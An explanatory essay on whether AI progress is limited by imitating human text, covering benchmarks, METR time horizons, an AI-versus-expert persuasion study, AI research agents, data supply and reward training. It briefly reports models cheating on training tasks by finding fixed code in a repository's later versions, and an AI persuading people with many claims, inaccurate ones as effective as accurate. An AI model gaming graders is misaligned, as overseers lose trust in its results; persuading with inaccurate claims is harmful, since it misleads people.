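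OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. The difference could be due to chance.

The improvement also seems to go beyond greater reliability. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro together solved only 17% of the test's problems. Epoch AI combined 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models, and estimated that repeating them indefinitely would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. But later models may have had better pretraining as well as more reward training, so their scores don't settle the dispute over elicitation.

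These scores also don't refute the prediction claim, because they come from reward-trained models that use a lot of computation on each problem. GPT-5 Pro could also search the web and run code.

Whoever wrote each problem also knew the answer, so a perfect score can show that a model has a wider range than any one mathematician, but not that it can do mathematics beyond what the whole profession can do. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed Tier 4, solved only 3% of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's main test.

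### Longer tasks

METR compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's older measurements, which Epoch AI collected, this horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4, 39 minutes for o1 and a little over two hours for GPT-5.

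A time horizon measures difficulty, and it applies only to tasks like the ones METR chose. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time.

The estimates become less reliable as models improve, because finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it sometimes fails. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of just under five hours, but the uncertainty range was from under two hours to more than 20. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its February progress report described even the larger set as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, because a model that passes almost every task could have a horizon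 of 20 hours or 200.

METR published a new version with much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, whereas it previously doubled about every four months. This shows no slowdown either, although METR's longest tasks now rely on estimates of how long people would take.

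Success on such tasks doesn't always carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. The company data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give the models.

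### Persuading people

Researchers can measure whether an argument changes somebody's mind, although no program can decide whether it is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average change compared with that group, in points:

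| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI had a larger estimated effect than any individual debater or member of the public.

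Forty-three debaters then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The training made no statistically significant difference to their persuasiveness, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to similar lengths and delays, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

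The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the change in opinion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who believe in an imitation ceiling might predict something close to this result, with the AI arguing about as well as an excellent debater but much faster. The result is also a reason not to be reassured by such a ceiling, since speed alone was enough to beat the experts.

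The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These results cover text conversations between strangers in paid online studies. Canvassers might do better face to face, where an AI couldn't send long messages. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

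### Forecasting

A forecast is harder to check than a proof, because the outcome comes later and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Tournaments therefore score many forecasts, often by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, so that lower scores are better. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

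The studies described earlier suggest that models are competitive with people at predicting experimental results but not far ahead, and that they have more trouble judging which of their predictions to trust.

### Doing research

AI agents have beaten human experts at parts of AI research where a program can score the result. Examples include tuning the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Open-ended research also requires choosing what to try and deciding whether the evidence answers the question.

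In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data that differ from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question but not the paper. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

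Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, while people fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on examples they had picked or invented. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. After a few signals from inside a model didn't work, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

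Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. One of three submissions from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and review outcomes depend partly on chance. In NeurIPS's experiments, a second committee would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted. The original authors' rejections are therefore better evidence of the work's quality, though they cover fewer papers.

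### Below the standard of a competent employee

Newer models still have trouble with judgement. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

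Epoch found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month and presented it as a model for professional work such as building financial spreadsheets (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

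### Imitation or checking

A limit set by imitation doesn't explain this pattern well. Under such a limit, systems would become about as good as experts at research, since their training text includes vast numbers of research papers, and then stop improving. Instead they have kept improving at mathematics but remain below competent people at research. Imitation may still explain part of the shortfall in research, because published papers seldom describe the ideas their authors abandoned or how they knew when to abandon them.

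The results correspond more closely to whether a program can check the answer. Systems have advanced furthest where a program can reward correct answers, and they struggle where success depends on an expert's opinion. Persuasion is a partial exception, since the AI beat experts without a program to check its arguments, but it did so by writing more.

Checkable tasks also tend to be shorter and more clearly defined, so models could be struggling with research because it is long or vague. METR's philosophy task suggests that length isn't the only cause, since scoring an argument doesn't take weeks and models still did worse than people. However, if such a test treats people's verdicts as correct, a model that judged arguments better than people would lose marks for disagreeing with them, and would appear capped at human level even if it wasn't.

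The range of tasks that can be checked may also grow. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models to do better research by using the reviewers' verdicts as rewards. The experiment couldn't establish whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

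## Forecasts and resource estimates on when the limit gives way

A limit that comes from imitating people should weaken as developers train models on things other than human writing. How soon that happens depends on how much human text is left, how much computation goes into reward training, how many tasks have a trustworthy reward, and whether models can keep learning after release. Developers publish little about any of this, so most figures are outsiders' estimates.

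### The remaining text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public human text. If trends continue, they expect the largest training sets to match that stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on extra text so that it performs well but needs less compute to run.

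*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate that the stock of human text is about 400 trillion tokens and will run out in 2028. A rough extrapolation gives a similar date. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, a 50-fold increase in four years. At that rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2027. Two models give only a crude trend, but growth is so fast that doubling the stock would delay the date by less than nine months. Llama 3 used just under 4% of the estimated stock, so JustisMills's illustrative figure of 5% was reasonable for 2024.

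Running out of new text wouldn't necessarily stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could generate data, use data from fields where it is plentiful, or learn more from each token. The first year of their forecast range is nearly over, and Epoch AI's index has shown no slowdown. Outsiders can't tell whether the text hasn't run short yet or other methods are making up for it.

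### The share of computation spent on rewards

The clearest published figure comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more computation than pretraining. On Cursor's own test, the model kept improving, especially on hard tasks. This is one coding model tested by its maker, so it is weak evidence of how computation is split between pretraining and later training in general-purpose systems.

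Two reports give indirect evidence of a similar shift elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, new pretraining explains little of the improvement between these models. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that a major supplier of training data now works mostly on reinforcement learning. But the supplier's workload doesn't measure how much computation its customers use for reinforcement learning.

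The share also depends on whether one counts calculations or chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing answers. Under these assumptions, a laboratory that divided its calculations equally between the two could spend 43% to 88% of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

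Byrnes argues that computation is a poor guide to how much training changes a model. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he pointed out that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reward training may generate thousands of tokens for a single pass-or-fail result. If 3% of attempts pass, each result carries only about 0.2 bits of information on average. He described current practice as sprinkling a little goal-directed training on top of imitation, and accepted Liron's description of it as a "thin layer".

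Even a thin layer of reward training can matter a great deal. Epoch AI agrees that more search is often more efficient than more reward training for solving problems already within a model's reach. But it says reward training also makes some tasks possible that no amount of search could reach before, although it considers the data on how such training scales limited. The base model also matters, as Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better prediction in pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

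### The supply of checked tasks

To train AI on rewards, developers need environments, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website, and tasks with a grader that scores the result. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published what they had learned from 18 people in this largely secretive business. The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, but demand was growing quickly for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

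Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so $1 billion spent only on tasks would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion, at an estimated $2,400 of computation per task. The actual number of tasks would be smaller because a convincing copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

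The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the main constraint is producing more tasks without letting their quality fall, not money. Models can cheat on a task, for instance by finding the corrected code in a later version of the repository, and it takes many rounds of testing to prevent this.

Several interviewees also wanted training tasks to be easy enough that the model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The model can already do such tasks occasionally, so training on them is likely to look like elicitation. But one interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model always fails, because they can become learnable as it trains on easier ones. Repeating this process could take a model far beyond its initial abilities.

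How far training can take a model beyond human ability is less clear. A task that a model always fails may be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve each task independently before it was used. Training only on problems that people can solve could make a model more reliable than experts across a huge range of work, but it gives the model no practice at problems that experts can't solve. Developers can also use problems that nobody has solved if a program can check the answers, as with proofs or faster algorithms.

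### Rewards where no exact check exists

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish between judging an action in advance and measuring its results. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what the expert already appreciates. Silver and Sutton think judging in advance usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model can't discover a better strategy that its judges undervalue. If people bake the cake and say whether they liked it, a recipe the expert would have rejected can earn a high score.

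They call such rewards "grounded". A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A neural network could choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. It could then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied, so that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

The proposal still relies on imperfect checks. A health assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend medication the user doesn't need. The user's complaints could correct this, but only if the user notices the harm. Measuring results can also be slow, as in drug trials. Silver and Sutton report no experiment showing how well their combined rewards would work.

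Developers already use a faster method, having a language model grade the work against a list of criteria. This extends reward training to reports and slides, but the grader may miss whatever the list leaves out. Programming has a mild form of the same problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests even though some are much better engineered.

### Learning after release

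Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of experience, as people do. Today's models mostly handle short episodes and carry little from one to the next. Developers can give a model notes from earlier work, but its weights usually stay fixed until the next round of training.

Byrnes considers this a lasting weakness. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans invented language, science and a global economy without an outside teacher, and he doubts that the models could do anything similar. He allows that a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept if people already had all the ingredients. But he doesn't expect it to spend months building further ideas on that concept while the concept exists only in its context, the text it can process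 at one time.

Liron suggested a simple remedy, in which a program takes notes on the model's work and retrains the model every few days. Composer 1.5 already does the note-taking part, since Cursor trained it to summarise its work when its context fills up. Cursor says the model's accuracy holds up as the context length varies. That helps with long programming jobs, but it doesn't show that a summary could hold a whole new field of knowledge.

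The harder question about retraining is how to decide what the model should learn from its own work. Nobody can supply human examples from a field that doesn't exist yet, so Byrnes concludes that the model would have to keep whatever leads to good results. It would then no longer be learning mainly by imitation.

### What the forecasters expect

Silver and Sutton expect experience to become the main source of improvement and eventually to dwarf human data. They think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects. They argue that a model trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and that no amount of imitation would have corrected it. People improved on those ideas by making predictions and running experiments, so AI systems will have to do the same.

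Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million itself. This supports their view that machine-made data can far exceed human data, at least where a program can check it. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to go further by using reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital. AlphaProof is weaker support for that plan because it started from human proofs.

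Cotton-Barratt expected language models to pass human level by two routes. One was fine-tuning on a measure of success. He thought this would work well for chess or persuasion, but not soon for building a profitable company. The other was scaffolding, software that breaks a job into prompts, passes results between them and lets the model use tools. Scaffolding gives a model time to reflect and improve its answers. Developers could then train the next model on those answers and repeat the process.

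He guessed in 2023 that each such upgrade would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress. That cost range is too wide to predict when the limit would give way. The process also works only if more thinking keeps producing better answers. Otherwise, he noted, it might stop at what a group of people could achieve by working slowly and carefully. He thought full automation of research and of running organisations was most likely 5 to 15 years away.

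Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not consider language models a viable path to human-level AI, Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting in the world, and he favours systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. New mathematical proofs by AI don't refute his view, because a system could prove theorems and still lack abilities that every child has. But they do show that a system without human-level general intelligence can exceed human achievement in a particular field.

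Byrnes holds a similar view about lasting gaps, but in June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" from his 2023 post. He explained that chess programs haven't plateaued either, since each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, yet no chess program will take over the world. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess program's score would level off at 50% even as its chess kept improving. He thinks language models may likewise keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that a world-changing AI would need.

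The correction makes Byrnes's view harder to test, because rising benchmark scores now count against it only if the benchmarks measure the abilities he thinks are missing. One example he gives is working in a complicated programming language that someone spent a year inventing and never put online. One reader objected that the obvious path to powerful AI is a language model with enormous amounts of varied reward training. Byrnes replied that he already includes such training in the term "language model" and still expects the gaps to remain.

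### Doubting language models without being reassured

Byrnes told Liron that if he had to pick a number, he would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. He expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI than language models, one that learns and plans as flexibly as a human brain. He said he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models could reach that ability by themselves.

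His reason is that much of the decency in present systems comes from imitating people. A system that chooses actions for their results lacks it unless somebody works out how to build it in. Letting a language model keep rewriting its own knowledge according to what works would remove the ceiling, but he expects it would also gradually displace the habits the model learned from people, which are the main reason to think it safe.

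This conclusion depends on his view that goal-directed learning makes systems ruthless by default, which others dispute. Silver and Sutton think an agent could notice when its behaviour distresses people and change course, and that people could correct a bad reward before it did great damage. But they say agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. Like him, they don't treat the limits of human data as protection.

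Many people overlook that someone can doubt language models and still think AI is dangerous. Byrnes cites Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, which accepts that AI could match people in general ability, that such an AI would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life may be impossible. Constantin doubts only that larger language models will reach that level soon.

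Doubters of this kind may have more time, but they can't say how much. In June 2026 Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but said it could easily arrive earlier or later than that. He also thinks that with better algorithms, the computation behind GPT-4 would be plenty. A rule that restricts only the largest training runs might therefore not cover such a system, and he worries that the rule could even speed up the search for better algorithms.

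### Signs that the limit has gone

The limit could disappear in some fields years before others. One useful sign that it is disappearing would be a model that improves at large *k*, when it is allowed many attempts per problem, without a teacher. Suppose a base model fails a problem in all 10,000 independent attempts, so its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.03%. If the model solves the problem one time in ten after reward training, the training has raised that chance more than 300-fold.

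Small models have already made gains of this kind on artificial tasks, though with far fewer attempts. These gains show that rewards can take a model beyond what it learned from text. They would show that the model has gone beyond people only if capable people had tried the same problems and failed.

A system that outperformed experts in a field with no exact checker would be stronger evidence against a general limit. Researchers could ask experts and a system to commit to choices before anyone knows the outcome, such as which drugs to test or which businesses to fund. Gathering enough results would take time. Suppose a system's average error score is 0.18 and the experts' is 0.20, while the difference on a single forecast typically varies by 0.2. The system's lead would stand out clearly from chance only after about 400 independent forecasts. To test skill, the experts would also need a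 comparable amount of time and information, since the AI's lead in the persuasion experiments seems to have come mainly from volume.

A third sign would be a method that works even though experts can't at first follow it, as happened with AlphaGo's Move 37. Being hard to follow is weak evidence alone, because bad proofs and nonsense are hard to follow too. The evidence is much better if experts predict that the method will fail, it succeeds repeatedly, and they later learn something from it they can use. The limit could also give way without this sign, since a new discovery can be easy to understand, like Astra's short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. People shouldn't wait for this sign before taking precautions. Silver and Sutton warn that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may become harder to interpret, so by the time experts are regularly baffled, they may also find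 it harder to tell what a system is trying to do.
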